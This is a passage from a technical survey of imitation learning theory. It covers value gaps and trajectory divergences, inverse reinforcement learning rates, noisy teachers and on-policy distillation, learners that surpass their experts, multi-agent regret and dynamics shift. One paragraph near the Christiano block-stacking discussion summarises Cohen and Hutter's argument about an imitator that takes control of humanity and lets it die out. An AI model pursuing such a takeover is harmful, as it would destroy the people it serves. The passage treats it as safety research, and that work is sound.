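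For a given number of demonstrations, the value gap in Walker2d was about the same at every episode length. In BeamRider it shrank a little in longer episodes, perhaps because longer demonstrations contain more examples. The theorem for deterministic experts doesn't strictly apply to Walker2d, which has continuous actions, but the result is consistent with it.

The value gap grew with episode length in a task where a small language model had to close a sequence of brackets in the right order. Longer sequences need a more complicated policy, and Foster and colleagues found that a rough measure of the expert network's complexity also grew with length. Episode length can therefore matter if it makes the expert's policy harder to learn.

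They also compared two ways of predicting an imitator's return in Walker2d without using the reward. For imitators trained with the squared error, the error on held-out demonstrations predicted the return poorly, and policies with nearly the same error had quite different returns. The estimated Hellinger distance between the trajectory distributions tracked the return well.

### Rates for inverse reinforcement learning

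Earlier error bounds for inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) shrank only in proportion to 1/√N, even though IRL uses the transition probabilities as well as the demonstrations and so might be expected to need less data than cloning. In May 2026 Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved a rate of 1/N for maximum entropy IRL and explained how it relates to maximum likelihood.

Maximum likelihood selects the reward whose best policy, with the entropy bonus, makes the recorded actions most likely. With unlimited data, both methods have the same solution. With limited data, their solutions are guaranteed to match if the transitions are deterministic but can differ if the transitions are random.

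Suppose traffic normally delays the delivery robot one day in ten, but four of the 20 recorded days happened to have delays. Maximum entropy IRL fits the low number of deliveries, so it may underestimate how much the expert valued delivering. Maximum likelihood fits only what the expert did in each state, so the extra delays don't distort its estimate. But when transitions are random, its optimisation problem is not convex in general, and an algorithm may get stuck on a poor solution. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether any method can make the best use of the data and still be practical to compute.

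They also show that cloning with the logarithmic loss is itself a form of maximum entropy IRL, in which the possible rewards are the logarithms of the candidate policies' action probabilities, multiplied by β, the strength of the entropy bonus. The choice between cloning and IRL therefore depends partly on whether the reward or the policy is assumed to be simpler. IRL should need fewer demonstrations if a few features describe the reward but the resulting policy is complicated, and cloning should need fewer if the policy is simpler than the reward.

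Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of d features, the transitions are deterministic, and some reward in the class explains the expert exactly. Then the KL divergence between the expert's and learner's trajectory distributions shrinks in proportion to d/N, where N is the number of demonstrations. Classical theory for large N gives about d/(2N). With ten features and 1,000 demonstrations, the KL is about 0.005, so by Pinsker's inequality the trajectory TV is at most about 0.05. Increasing the demonstrations to 4,000 divides the KL by four but only halves the bound on TV, so a 1/N rate in KL gives a 1/√N rate in TV.

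Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that no method in this setting can improve on their 1/N rate for the squared error in the reward weights by more than logarithmic factors. If no reward in the class explains the expert exactly, the KL divergence stops falling at a level set by the best available approximation. This always happens with a deterministic expert, because the entropy bonus makes the learner give every action some probability. But if the true reward is a weighted sum of the same features, the learner can keep the value gap small without matching the expert's trajectories.

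The table below omits constant and logarithmic factors. It assumes a Markovian expert, since an expert with memory can require exponentially more demonstrations to achieve a small TV between return distributions. Any class Π in the table must include the expert's policy.

| Criterion | Expert | Access | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value gap, average over datasets | Deterministic or randomising | Demonstrations only, or queries | $SH^2/N$ |
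| Value gap, average over datasets | Deterministic | Known transitions | Smaller of $SH^{3/2}/N$ and $H\sqrt{S/N}$ |
| Value gap, one dataset | Deterministic, in Π | Demonstrations only | $R\log\lvert\Pi\rvert/N$ |
| Value gap, one dataset | Randomising, in Π | Demonstrations only | $\sigma\sqrt{\log\lvert\Pi\rvert/N}+R\log\lvert\Pi\rvert/N$ |
| TV between actions in one state | Randomising | Demonstrations only | $\sqrt{A/N}$ |
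| Trajectory TV | Deterministic, in Π | Demonstrations only | $\log\lvert\Pi\rvert/N$ |
| Trajectory TV | Randomising, in Π | Demonstrations only | $\sqrt{\log\lvert\Pi\rvert/N}$ |
| Trajectory KL | Optimal with entropy bonus for a reward with d features | Known, deterministic transitions | $d/N$ |
| Squared error in reward weights | Optimal with entropy bonus for a reward with d features | Known, deterministic transitions | $\beta d/N$ |

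## Imperfect experts and limited learners: when the two measures disagree

The rates above assume that the recordings show the behaviour the learner should reproduce, and usually that the learner can reproduce it. But demonstrators make mistakes, act on information the recordings leave out, and move in ways that some learners can't. A learner may then earn less reward as it gets closer to the recorded behaviour.

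### Experts that make mistakes

Suppose a task takes 100 steps and one wrong step spoils the result. The expert knows every step but has a 5% chance of slipping at each one, so the recorded expert succeeds in 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, of episodes. A learner that reproduces the recordings perfectly has a TV of 0 from the recorded expert, but a value gap of 0.994 relative to an expert who never slips. Learning to act without slips would close that value gap and raise the TV from the recorded expert to 0.994.

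Sriraman and colleagues analyse this situation. At each step, the expert in the data follows a clean policy with probability 1 − η and otherwise draws an action from a noise distribution ν:

$$\pi_{\eta}(a\mid s)=(1-\eta)\,\pi_E(a\mid s)+\eta\,\nu(a\mid s)$$

The learner sees only this noisy expert, but its value gap is measured against the clean one.

If the clean expert is deterministic, a learner with many examples of every state could remove the noise by taking the most common action in each state. The clean action has a probability of at least 1 − η. If the noise picks any single action with probability at most ρ, every other action has a probability of at most ηρ, so the clean action is the most common whenever η(1 + ρ) is below 1. Without such a limit, the data may not identify the clean expert. For example, recordings with 60% left turns and 40% right turns could come from an expert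 whose clean action is left, or from one whose clean action is right but whose noise turns it left 60% of the time.

The harder problem is getting examples of the right states. In the worst case, a slip takes the expert off the clean path for good. Only recordings with 99 correct steps in a row then show what the clean expert does at step 100, and that is about one recording in 160. For a deterministic clean expert and a return of at most 1, Sriraman and colleagues prove that cloning adapted to known noise reaches a value gap of ε with a number of demonstrations of order

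$$N\approx(1-\eta)^{-(H+2)}\,\frac{\log|\Pi|}{\varepsilon}$$

They also prove that every method that relies on demonstrations alone needs exponentially many of them in the worst case. With a 5% error rate, the first factor is 187 for 100 steps and about 150 billion for 500 steps. If 10,000 demonstrations from a clean expert were enough, the noisy expert would have to supply 1.9 million for the shorter task and more than a quadrillion for the longer one. The factor stays small when the expert slips less than about once per episode. With 500 steps and an error rate of 0.2%, it is 2.7.

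A learner that can query the noisy expert in its own states avoids most of this cost. Bad advice at step 12 spoils one label, but the learner doesn't have to act on it, so it can still reach step 13 on the clean path and ask again. For a deterministic expert, if η is at most α and no single wrong action is too common, the number of episodes with queries is of order

$$N\approx\frac{\log|\Pi|}{\varepsilon\,(1-\alpha(1+\rho))^2}$$

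The effect of noise no longer depends on the horizon. With α = 0.05 and ρ = 0.1, noise raises the requirement by about 12%, whether the task has 100 steps or 500.

When the expert randomises, the known guarantee for queries grows with H², which is polynomial but still large. Suppose the noise is known and the learner has to come within a squared Hellinger distance of ε of the clean expert. At a 5% error rate, ignoring constants and a shared factor of log|Π|/ε², the bound for a 100-step task is lower for demonstrations (about 3,500) than for queries (about 11,000 episodes). For 500 steps, the bounds are about 3 trillion demonstrations and 277,000 episodes of queries.

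### What noisy teachers mean for distillation

Foster and colleagues proved that querying the expert doesn't improve on cloning in the worst case if the expert is clean and the policy class contains it. Yet engineers often find that language models learn better from on-policy distillation, in which a teacher model gives feedback on the student's own text, than from fine-tuning on the teacher's finished answers. This may be because the student is too small to copy its teacher, but the advantage also appears when both have the same architecture. Sriraman and colleagues suggest that the teacher's mistakes are the reason.

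Based on their theory, they also recommend a change to standard on-policy distillation, in which the student samples its answer at random. In their version, NAIL, the student writes the most probable token each time, as it would in use, and training then moves its next-token probabilities towards the teacher's at every point in that answer.

The first test of this used small transformers that had to add 31 numbers modulo 7, writing down each running total. Cloning learned fastest from a clean teacher. A noisy teacher had a 20% chance at each step of replacing the total with a random digit, and after its first wrong total it wrote only random digits. It therefore produced a fully correct chain about once in 340 attempts. With this teacher, both versions of NAIL, which differ in the direction of the KL divergence, reached perfect accuracy. Cloning and both versions of standard distillation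 learned nothing, even after more than a million interactions with the teacher.

The second test used GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a teacher of about a billion parameters and a student of 270 million. The student initially solved 9.09% of the problems, while the teacher solved 59.89% with normal sampling. To create a noisy teacher, Sriraman and colleagues raised the teacher's sampling temperature to 4, which made its text so random that it got every problem wrong.

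With the normal teacher, all the on-policy methods clearly beat cloning, and the best reached about 40%. With the noisy teacher, cloning and standard distillation left the student below its starting score. According to the paper's main text, only NAIL with the student's distribution first in the KL divergence remained effective, but according to its appendix, both versions of NAIL improved on the starting score. Either way, a student could learn from a teacher that scored 0%, because the teacher's next-token probabilities still carried some information when the text so far made sense.

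The experiments therefore support on-policy training, but the student's own random choices can lead it to states where the teacher's advice is worthless. In the addition task, a little randomness in the student's answers did no harm, but a lot hurt both versions of NAIL. Both kinds of noise were also extreme. Teachers in ordinary use rarely write random digits after one error. In some of the easier addition tasks, a small amount of noise helped cloning, perhaps because it showed the learner unusual states. The advantage with the normal GSM-8K teacher may also come from the student's smaller size.

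### Learners that beat their teachers

A learner can sometimes avoid its teachers' mistakes without asking them anything. In a given chess position, for example, players of a certain level might find the best move 60% of the time and otherwise choose evenly among four weaker moves. A learner that matches these frequencies also finds the best move 60% of the time, while one that always plays the most common move finds it every time but has a TV distance of 0.4 from the players.

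Language models make this adjustment through the sampling temperature. At a temperature of 1, the model samples from the probabilities it has learned, and as the temperature approaches 0, it nearly always picks the most probable option. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved that when all the teachers face the same situations equally often, the learner needs a temperature below 1 to beat every one of them. At a temperature of 1, the learner's average reward is the average of the teachers' rewards, so it can't exceed the best teacher's.

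They tested this by training transformers on human games from the website Lichess, using only games by players below a certain rating. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

Most of the gain came from a small number of positions. For the model trained on players rated below 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of best moves from 22.6% to 29.6%. The estimated chance of winning rose by an average of only 2.15 percentage points per position, but by more than 5 points in some positions. One would expect this if weak players mostly play reasonably and then blunder at a critical moment, each in their own way.

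When most players share a mistake, always playing the most common move reinforces it. If 60% of players fall into a trap, a model that samples from their moves avoids it 40% of the time, while one that always plays the most common move falls into it every time. Zhang and colleagues suspect that something similar limited the 1500 model. Players in that group chose less varied moves, so their errors may have cancelled out less. Zhang and colleagues also stress that removing errors is different from finding ideas that no human expert could have had.

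In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), Abreu, Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with facts about a fictional world. Each simulated expert knew 20% of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. A language model trained on texts by 100 such experts answered over 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0, but was only about as accurate as the experts at temperature 1.

They also describe a way to beat every expert without lowering the temperature. Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions and 10% of medical questions correctly, a doctor does the reverse, and each writes about their own subject 90% of the time. On an exam with equal numbers of legal and medical questions, each scores 50%. A learner that matches their pooled writing answers 90% of legal questions as the lawyer would and 10% as the doctor would, so it gets 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, of them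 right, and the same holds for medical questions. The experts' own writings are also correct 82% of the time, because they mostly choose topics they know, so the learner does better only when someone else chooses the questions.

Other methods leave the expert's behaviour deliberately. The objective that Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations*, minimise is

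$$\max_{r\in\mathcal R}\big[J_r(\pi_E)-J_r(\pi)\big]-\lambda\,\mathrm{Int}(\pi)$$

The first part is the worst-case value gap. Int(π) is a curiosity bonus, which is high when the learner reaches situations that a model trained on the demonstrations predicts badly. When λ is above 0, the best policy under this objective generally differs from the expert's, even with unlimited data. Zhao and colleagues report better-than-expert results on Atari games and simulated robots, but acknowledge that curiosity may reward things the demonstrations don't imply. Syed and Schapire's method guarantees its improvement by assuming which features are good, whereas the curiosity bonus may reward unfamiliar situations that are bad.

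### Experts that see more than the learner

A prize is equally likely to be behind the left or the right door. Opening the correct door earns 1, opening the wrong one earns 0, and ringing a bell earns 0.8. The expert can see where the prize is and always opens the correct door, but the learner can't see the prize's location and the recordings don't include it.

| Policy | TV from the expert's recorded choices | Value | Value gap |
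|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Learner opens each door half the time | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Learner always rings the bell | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

In the recordings, the expert chooses the left door half the time and the right door half the time, and the first learner reproduces these frequencies exactly. More demonstrations would only confirm that the frequencies are correct. The second learner earns more reward than the first, although it never takes any action the expert takes.

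This doesn't contradict the TV bound on the value gap, which requires the reward to depend only on what the recordings contain. If the recordings included the prize's position, the first learner's TV would be 0.5, equal to its value gap. When the expert chooses the left door, the prize is always on the left, but when the learner chooses it, the prize is there only half the time.

A learner can sometimes infer the hidden information while acting. Suppose there are two rooms in a row, without bells, and the prize is on the same side in both. The expert always opens two left doors or two right doors. A clone that has learned to choose "same side as last time" does so even after finding nothing behind the first door, and earns 1 out of 2 on average. A learner that switches sides after finding nothing averages 1.5. It can't learn to switch from the demonstrations, because the expert never opens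 a wrong door, but an expert asked what to do after opening one would say to switch. If the recordings list only which doors were opened, the clone's TV is 0 and the better learner's is 0.5.

*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) gives airline pricing as an example. The experts know about seasons and special events that are missing from the data. Changing operating costs also affect the recorded prices, but the experts don't know these costs when they set their profit margins. If high costs last several days, high prices follow high prices in the data, and a clone may wrongly model the expert as raising a price because yesterday's was high.

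Shao and colleagues' method predicts the expert's action from the history, which may contain clues about the season. To avoid the false pattern, it uses records old enough that the costs at that time no longer affect today's, which requires knowing roughly how long such disturbances last. The method aims for the expert's average action given the history. An average is sensible for a ticket price, but if the expert sometimes goes through one door and sometimes through another, the average can lead into the wall between them.

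Another solution is to choose an expert that knows less. In the bell example, an expert that couldn't see the prize would ring, and a learner that copied it would earn 0.8 instead of 0.5. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation* (2026) found a similar effect when computer programs served as experts for planning under uncertainty. Experts with full information produced demonstrations quickly, but those demonstrations tended to be worse for training. The best learners copied an expert that planned for 30 possible futures at once. The task rewarded planning ahead, which may have favoured that expert.

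### Learners that can't copy the expert

A learner may also be unable to do what the expert does, because it has fewer sensors, a smaller network or a slower arm. Misspecification means that no policy in the learner's class equals the expert's. The closest policy in the class depends on the measure, and training may not find it.

Suppose an expert makes 100 choices between two buttons and always presses the right one. In one episode in 1,000, it also presses a help button. The learner has to choose between two policies:

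- The first copies the expert perfectly but never presses the help button. Its TV from the expert is 0.001.
- The second presses the help button when the expert would, but flips a coin for the other 100 choices. Its TV is almost 1.

Cloning with the logarithmic loss selects the second policy if the help button appears even once in the data, because the first policy gives that recording a probability of zero. The first policy's loss is then infinite, however well it does on the other recordings.

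Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, study how much worse a trained policy can be than the best policy in its class. For next-token prediction, which is behavioural cloning applied to text, they find that in the worst case the ratio of the trained policy's error to the best policy's error grows at least in proportion to the text's length H. If the best policy has an error of 0.0001 and the text has 1,000 tokens, the trained policy's error could be around 0.1, ignoring constants. They think it unlikely that any efficient algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case. Whether querying the expert would help is partly an open question.

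A learner that finds the policy closest to the expert's may still end up with a useless one. In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, Paul Christiano describes a person who stacks blocks in about three seconds 95% of the time and knocks the pile over the other 5%. A robot can knock the blocks over just as the person does, but it needs ten seconds to stack them. Christiano argues that, by many natural definitions, the robot imitates the person best by failing every time. The table below compares three measures on this example, treating fast success, slow success and failure as separate outcomes.

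| Robot | Blocks stacked | TV | Jensen–Shannon | KL, robot first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails | 0% | 0.95 | 0.59 | 3.0 |
| Stacks slowly 95% of the time, otherwise fails | 95% | 0.95 | 0.66 | ∞ |
| Always stacks slowly | 100% | 1 | 0.69 | ∞ |

The last two measures give the best score to the robot that always fails, because failing is the only thing it can do exactly as the person does. TV scores that robot the same as one that stacks the blocks as reliably as the person. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, the value gap is 0.95 for the robot that always fails, 0 for the one that is as reliable as the person, and −0.05 for the one that always succeeds.

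Christiano concludes that we can't guarantee that "the agent won't do anything I wouldn't do", and that we don't want this anyway, since the person never stacks blocks slowly. As a fallback, he suggests maximising a score for either the outcome or how well the actions reproduce what the person intended. That brings back the risks of optimising an imperfect reward, which he also wants to avoid.

One reply is that the result depends on the choice of measure. Ordinary cloning minimises the KL divergence with the person's distribution first. If the robot manages a three-second stack once in 1,000 attempts, this divergence is lowest when the robot tries to stack the blocks 95% of the time. Another reply is that the recordings could note only whether the blocks were stacked, not how fast, which would make the second robot a perfect copy. But someone would have to decide that speed doesn't matter,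 which is reasonable for toy blocks but not for catching a falling glass.

In Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano proposes that the person act in a way the robot can copy. An evaluator tries to tell the two apart. The robot tries to pass for the person, and the person tries to pass for the robot but must always complete the task. In the example, the person would learn to stack slowly. Neither the robot nor the evaluator is trained to achieve results in the outside world, so Christiano expects fewer dangerous surprises than from maximising a score. The method works only for things that both can do in the same way, so it would fail at crossing a room if the person could only walk and the robot could only crawl.

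Cohen and Hutter assume the opposite, that an advanced imitator of humans will probably imitate them well. An imitator that took control of humanity and let it die out would be easy to distinguish from any human, so training should push strongly against it. Christiano's example is a problem for this argument only if the imitator remains unable to do important things that humans do. A slow arm is one such limitation, but a system that only writes text is limited by its knowledge and reasoning, and Cohen and Hutter assume these limits matter less as systems improve.

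### When behaviour is the goal

In all these examples the learner imitated the expert to get some result, so departing from the expert's behavior to earn more was an improvement, but it would be a failure if the purpose were to reproduce that behavior. A chess player rated 1100 who wants realistic practice, for example, needs an opponent that makes the mistakes people at that level make. Maia, a family of chess programs that McIlroy-Young and colleagues introduced in 2020, imitates human players, with a separate version for each rating band. Zhang and colleagues used three of these versions, for ratings from 1100 to 2000, as opponents when they calibrated their rating scale.

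Playing strength alone can't show whether such a program is human-like. The table compares three programs in the earlier position, where players find the best move 60% of the time and choose each of four weaker moves 10% of the time. Whenever the last program misses the best move, it plays a blunder that no human would play.

| Program | Chance of matching a given player's move | TV from the players | Best move played |
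|---|---|---|---|
| Samples moves as often as players do | 40% | 0 | 60% |
| Always plays the most common move | 60% | 0.4 | 100% |
| Best move 60% of the time, otherwise an inhuman blunder | 36% | 0.4 | 60% |

The third program finds the best move exactly as often as the players do, but someone practising against it would learn to wait for absurd mistakes. Move-matching accuracy, the share of human moves that a program predicts correctly, ranks it last. But accuracy ranks the second program first, although that program never makes a mistake here and would be too strong for the player who wanted practice. A program maximises accuracy by always choosing the most common human move, whereas a low TV requires it to choose each move about as often as people do.

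A program can therefore predict human moves well and still play much better than the humans it learned from, as Zhang and colleagues' models did at low temperature. Developers of a practice partner need to score move prediction and playing strength separately, and to check how often the program makes each kind of mistake. The second program is the right one for an analysis tool that tells a player which move most people would choose.

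## What neither measure guarantees

If a learner takes each action in each state exactly as often as the expert does at every step, its occupancy TV is 0, and so is its value gap for every reward that is summed over the steps. Even so, its returns may vary more from run to run than the expert's, it may be easier for an opponent to exploit, and it may fail when the environment changes, such as when a road closes.

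### Equal averages, unequal risk

In the corridor with two crates, the expert flips one coin for both crates and the learner flips a separate coin for each. If passing a crate on the left earns 1, the expert earns 0 or 2 with equal probability. The learner earns 0 with probability 1/4, 1 with probability 1/2, and 2 with probability 1/4. Both average 1, but the variance of the return is 1 for the expert and 0.5 for the learner. With 100 crates, both average 50, but the standard deviation is 50 for the expert and 5 for the learner.

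This learner takes less risk than the expert, but Lazzati and Metelli's September 2025 paper on return distributions gives a three-step example in which the learner takes more. The example is like a taxi driver's day. In the morning the driver earns 1 or 0, purely by luck. In the afternoon the driver can work and earn 1, or rest and earn 0. The expert works only after earning 0 in the morning, and so earns exactly 1 every day.

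The afternoon state doesn't record how the morning went, so a Markovian learner must rest with the same probability α after a good or a bad morning. It earns 0 with probability α/2, 1 with probability 1/2, and 2 with probability (1−α)/2. The Wasserstein distance between its return distribution and the expert's is 0.5 for every α. With α = 1/2, the learner's occupancy measure equals the expert's, but the learner still earns 0 on one day in four on average.

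A trajectory TV of 0 would exclude this failure. But Lazzati and Metelli's lower bound shows that when the expert has memory, achieving a small TV can require an extremely large amount of expert data, even if only the distributions of returns are compared. Their proof gives every combination of state, action and step its own power of ten as a reward. Every trajectory then has a different return, so matching the returns in TV means matching whole trajectories. Most of these returns differ only many places after the decimal point, and such differences barely affect the Wasserstein distance.

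Lazzati and Metelli therefore use the Wasserstein distance. If this distance is at most ε, the value gap is at most ε and the variances differ by at most 4Hε. Earlier methods by Santara and colleagues and by Lacotte and colleagues matched the average return plus the average over the worst episodes. However, they searched only among Markovian policies, none of which can copy the taxi driver.

The remedy is to let the policy depend on the reward earned so far, as well as on the state and the step. Whatever the expert remembers, some policy of this kind has exactly the expert's return distribution. One can build it by averaging the expert's action probabilities over all histories that reach the same state with the same total. Since every history might have its own total, Lazzati and Metelli round each reward to a multiple of θ, which adds at most Hθ to the Wasserstein distance. They give two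 algorithms, both for a known reward:

- RS-BC is behavioural cloning with the running total added to the state. It counts how often the expert chose each action in each state, at each step and with each total.
- RS-KT also needs the transition probabilities. It estimates the expert's return distribution from the demonstrations, then uses linear programming to find the policy whose return distribution comes closest.

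RS-KT needs on the order of H²/ε² demonstrations, regardless of the number of states and actions. Ignoring constants, that is about 300 demonstrations for an error of a tenth of the maximum return with 95% confidence. The bound for RS-BC grows in proportion to the number of states and to H⁶/ε³. Lazzati and Metelli proved no matching lower bounds, so the true requirements may be smaller.

The experiment compared both algorithms with ordinary cloning and MIMIC-MD on 50 random tasks, each with two states, two actions, five steps and an expert with memory. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance from the expert's return distribution.

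| Demonstrations | RS-BC | RS-KT | Cloning | MIMIC-MD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.081 | 0.095 | 0.099 | 0.127 |
| 300 | 0.022 | 0.030 | 0.072 | 0.074 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.011 | 0.068 | 0.068 |

The two Markovian methods' error stops falling at about 0.07, however much data they get. When the experts were Markovian too, ordinary cloning did slightly better than RS-BC because it had less to learn. Coarse rounding (θ = 0.5) kept RS-KT's error above 0.1, worse than cloning's. In tasks with 300 states, RS-BC's error was still 0.166 after 10,000 demonstrations, while the estimated return distribution that RS-KT relies on was within 0.008 of the true one. Lazzati and Metelli didn't run RS-KT there because the linear program was too slow, but its error could be at most about twice that 0.008.

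The main drawback of this criterion is that someone has to supply the reward, which imitation was supposed to make unnecessary. If the reward is unknown but the transitions are known, about SAH³/ε² demonstrations are enough to estimate the expert's return distribution under every possible reward at once. Lazzati and Metelli leave open whether any efficient algorithm can then find a policy that matches all of these distributions.

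### Other people can disobey

Occupancy measures cover only the states that a policy reaches. If a learner shares its environment with people pursuing their own goals, their actions may lead it into states that these measures don't cover.

Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, consider an app that recommends routes to drivers and learns from the recommendations of an earlier version. If all drivers obey, the problem is ordinary imitation with one joint policy, and the value gap is the largest loss that any driver suffers compared with the earlier version. But drivers obey only if they have no better option. Let σ be the app's policy and φ a rule by which driver i replaces some recommended actions with others. The app's regret is the most that any one driver can gain in this way while all the others obey:

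$$\mathcal R(\sigma)=\max_i\max_{\phi}\big[J_i(\pi_{\sigma,\phi})-J_i(\pi_{\sigma})\big]$$

Here J_i is driver i's value, π_σ is the drivers' behaviour when everyone obeys, and π_{σ,φ} is their behaviour when driver i follows φ instead. The regret gap is the learner's regret minus the expert's, 𝓡(σ) − 𝓡(σ_E). To see how it relates to the value gap, split the gain from a deviation into three parts:

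$$\begin{aligned}J_i(\pi_{\sigma,\phi})-J_i(\pi_{\sigma})={}&\big[J_i(\pi_{\sigma,\phi})-J_i(\pi_{\sigma_E,\phi})\big]\\&+\big[J_i(\pi_{\sigma_E,\phi})-J_i(\pi_{\sigma_E})\big]\\&+\big[J_i(\pi_{\sigma_E})-J_i(\pi_{\sigma})\big]\end{aligned}$$

The last line is driver i's ordinary value gap. The middle line is what the driver could already gain by disobeying the expert, which the learner can't change. The top line compares the learner with the expert after the driver has deviated, and the demonstrations may not cover that situation.

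Tang and colleagues use a two-player game to prove how bad this can be. The players share every reward, and each can press A, B or C.

1. At the start, the expert and the learner both recommend A to both players. If they obey, they enter a row of states that pay nothing.
2. If the first player presses B instead, the game moves to a side room. The expert would recommend C to both players there, but the learner recommends A.
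3. If the first player presses B again in the side room while the second presses A, the game pays 1 at every remaining step.

Nobody enters the side room while both players obey, so the learner and the expert have identical occupancy measures and trajectories. The value gap is therefore zero for every reward, and the trajectory TV is also zero. However, the expert's regret is 0, because a second player who presses C blocks the profitable path, while the learner's regret is H − 2. In a game of 100 steps, the first player can gain 98 points by ignoring the learner. More demonstrations wouldn't help, since none of them enters the side room.

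A large regret gap means that players have a reason to stop following the recommendations, and once they do, the value gap no longer describes what happens. It doesn't necessarily mean that anyone gets hurt, since both players in this game are better off when the first one disobeys.

A regret gap of zero for every possible reward and every deviation implies a value gap of zero, so it is the stronger criterion. But a regret gap of zero for a single reward does not imply a value gap of zero. Two drivers might do better sharing a slow road than travelling apart, and better still sharing a fast one. Neither driver then gains by leaving whichever road they share, so an app that sends both to the slow road has the same regret as one that sends both to the fast road, but a lower value. With a single agent the two gaps are equal, because the agent's regret is its shortfall from the best possible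 policy.

### What it takes to close the regret gap

The learner needs to know what the expert would recommend after a deviation, so either the demonstrations must cover the states that follow one or the expert must answer questions about them. For the first case, Tang and colleagues assume that the expert spends at least a fraction β of its time in every state. If a single wrong step lowers the return by at most u when the expert's recommendations are followed afterwards, the regret gap is at most of order εuH/β, where ε is the imitation error.

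This bound holds for both cloning and inverse reinforcement learning, and neither can do better in the worst case. Practising in the environment removes a factor of H from the bound on the value gap, but it can't show the learner what the expert would have recommended in the side room. With 1,000 states, β is at most 0.001, so the bound is at least 1,000 times εuH.

Two further algorithms bring the bound down to εuH:

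- MALICE gives more weight to demonstrations from states that the learner would reach more often than the expert if someone deviated.
- BLADES, a relative of DAgger, runs the learner with each possible deviation and asks the expert for recommendations in the states that result.

In both bounds, ε measures the error in the states that deviations lead to. MALICE may still need many demonstrations to make that error small, because some of those states are rare in its data. Both algorithms go through every deviation. With ten states and three actions, each player has about 200 trillion (3³⁰) ways to deviate. Tang and colleagues leave practical versions to future work.

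*Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025) studies two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. It measures success by the Nash gap, the sum of what each player could gain by switching to a best reply while the other's policy stays fixed. The experts in the paper play a Nash equilibrium, where this gap is zero.

Their hardest game has only three states. The second player chooses between a state where nothing happens and one where the two play a contest that favours a competent first player. An expert second player never enters the contest, so the demonstrations don't show how the first player would handle it. A learner in the first player's role may therefore handle it badly, in which case the second player gains by entering, even though entering against the expert would be a mistake.

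How much data a learner needs depends on a number that Freihaut and colleagues call C_max. It is the largest ratio of how often a state occurs when one player follows the expert and the other plays the best reply to some arbitrary policy to how often that state occurs in the data. If C_max is infinite, as when the contest never appears in the data, every method that relies on demonstrations alone has a Nash gap proportional to H in some game. If it is finite, any such method needs at least C_max/ε² demonstrations in the worst case. Cloning needs at most on the order of H⁴SA·C_max²/ε², where A is the larger of the two players' numbers of actions, so its dependence on ε is the best possible.

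C_max no longer matters when the learner can query the expert. Freihaut and colleagues' algorithm, MAIL-WARM, first learns how to reach each state at each step, then asks the expert what to do there. It needs on the order of H⁷S³A³/ε² queries, whereas the best earlier method needed a number proportional to 1/ε⁸. Halving the permitted Nash gap, ε, therefore multiplies the number of queries by 4 instead of 256.

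With ten states, two actions, ten steps and a permitted gap of 1, the bound is still 80 billion queries, ignoring constants and logarithms. The bound for cloning in the same setting is 200,000·C_max², which is smaller unless C_max exceeds about 600. Cloning therefore has the better existing guarantee in games where the demonstrations cover most of what an opponent might do.

Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026), in *Matching Multiple Experts*, ask when a small imitation error guarantees a small Nash gap. If the experts visit every state and the learners match their state-action occupancy measure exactly, the learners play the same equilibrium. Matching only how often the experts visit each state is not enough, even if they visit all of them. In the paper's example, two players visit each of three states exactly as often as the experts do, but choose different actions and earn a much lower reward.

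Checking the result is hard too. Even if one knows the whole game and how far the learner's occupancies are from an equilibrium's, calculating the smallest Nash gap the learner could have is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, for which nobody knows an efficient method.

The one simple guarantee covers experts with dominant strategies, meaning that each player's policy is the best one whatever the others do. With n players and an average TV of at most ε between each player's actions and the expert's, in the expert's states,

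$$\text{Nash gap}\le\frac{2n\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

For two players, an effective horizon of ten steps and ε = 0.001, the Nash gap is at most 0.4 out of a possible 10. In a sealed auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, bidding what the item is worth to you is the best strategy whatever the others do, but a poker player has no strategy that is best against every opponent.

For other games, Bergerault and colleagues add a term to the bound for how much a player's best reply can change when the other players' policies change slightly. In some games, the best reply can change completely after an arbitrarily small error, and the bound then gives no useful guarantee. They suggest that a bonus for randomness may help by making best replies change more gradually.

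### When the environment changes

Even with no other people involved, a learner reaches new states if the environment changes. Both measures depend on the transition probabilities, so a low score on either one before the change does not by itself guarantee a low score afterward.

*When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* (Agrawal, Jain and Nayyar, 2026) shows that if each transition distribution changes by a TV of at most ε′, the discounted state occupancy of a fixed policy changes by at most γε′/(1−γ). With γ = 0.99 and ε′ = 0.001, this bound is 0.099, so an expert and a learner with identical occupancies before the change could be almost 0.2 apart after it. With ε′ = 0.01, a single policy's occupancy can change by 0.99, so matching the expert before the change guarantees almost nothing afterward.

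The bound treats the expert's policy as fixed, but an expert with a goal would adapt to a change such as roadworks. A learner that has inferred a reward can adapt too, but whether it adapts correctly depends on which of the many possible rewards it inferred.

Suppose turning left leads to a delivery 90% of the time and turning right 60% of the time. The true reward is 1 for a delivery. Another reward gives 0.9 for turning left, 0.6 for turning right, and nothing for the delivery. Then roadworks reduce the success rate of turning left to 20%.

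| Reward | Value of left, before | Value of right, before | Value of left, after | Value of right, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For deliveries | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| For turning | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

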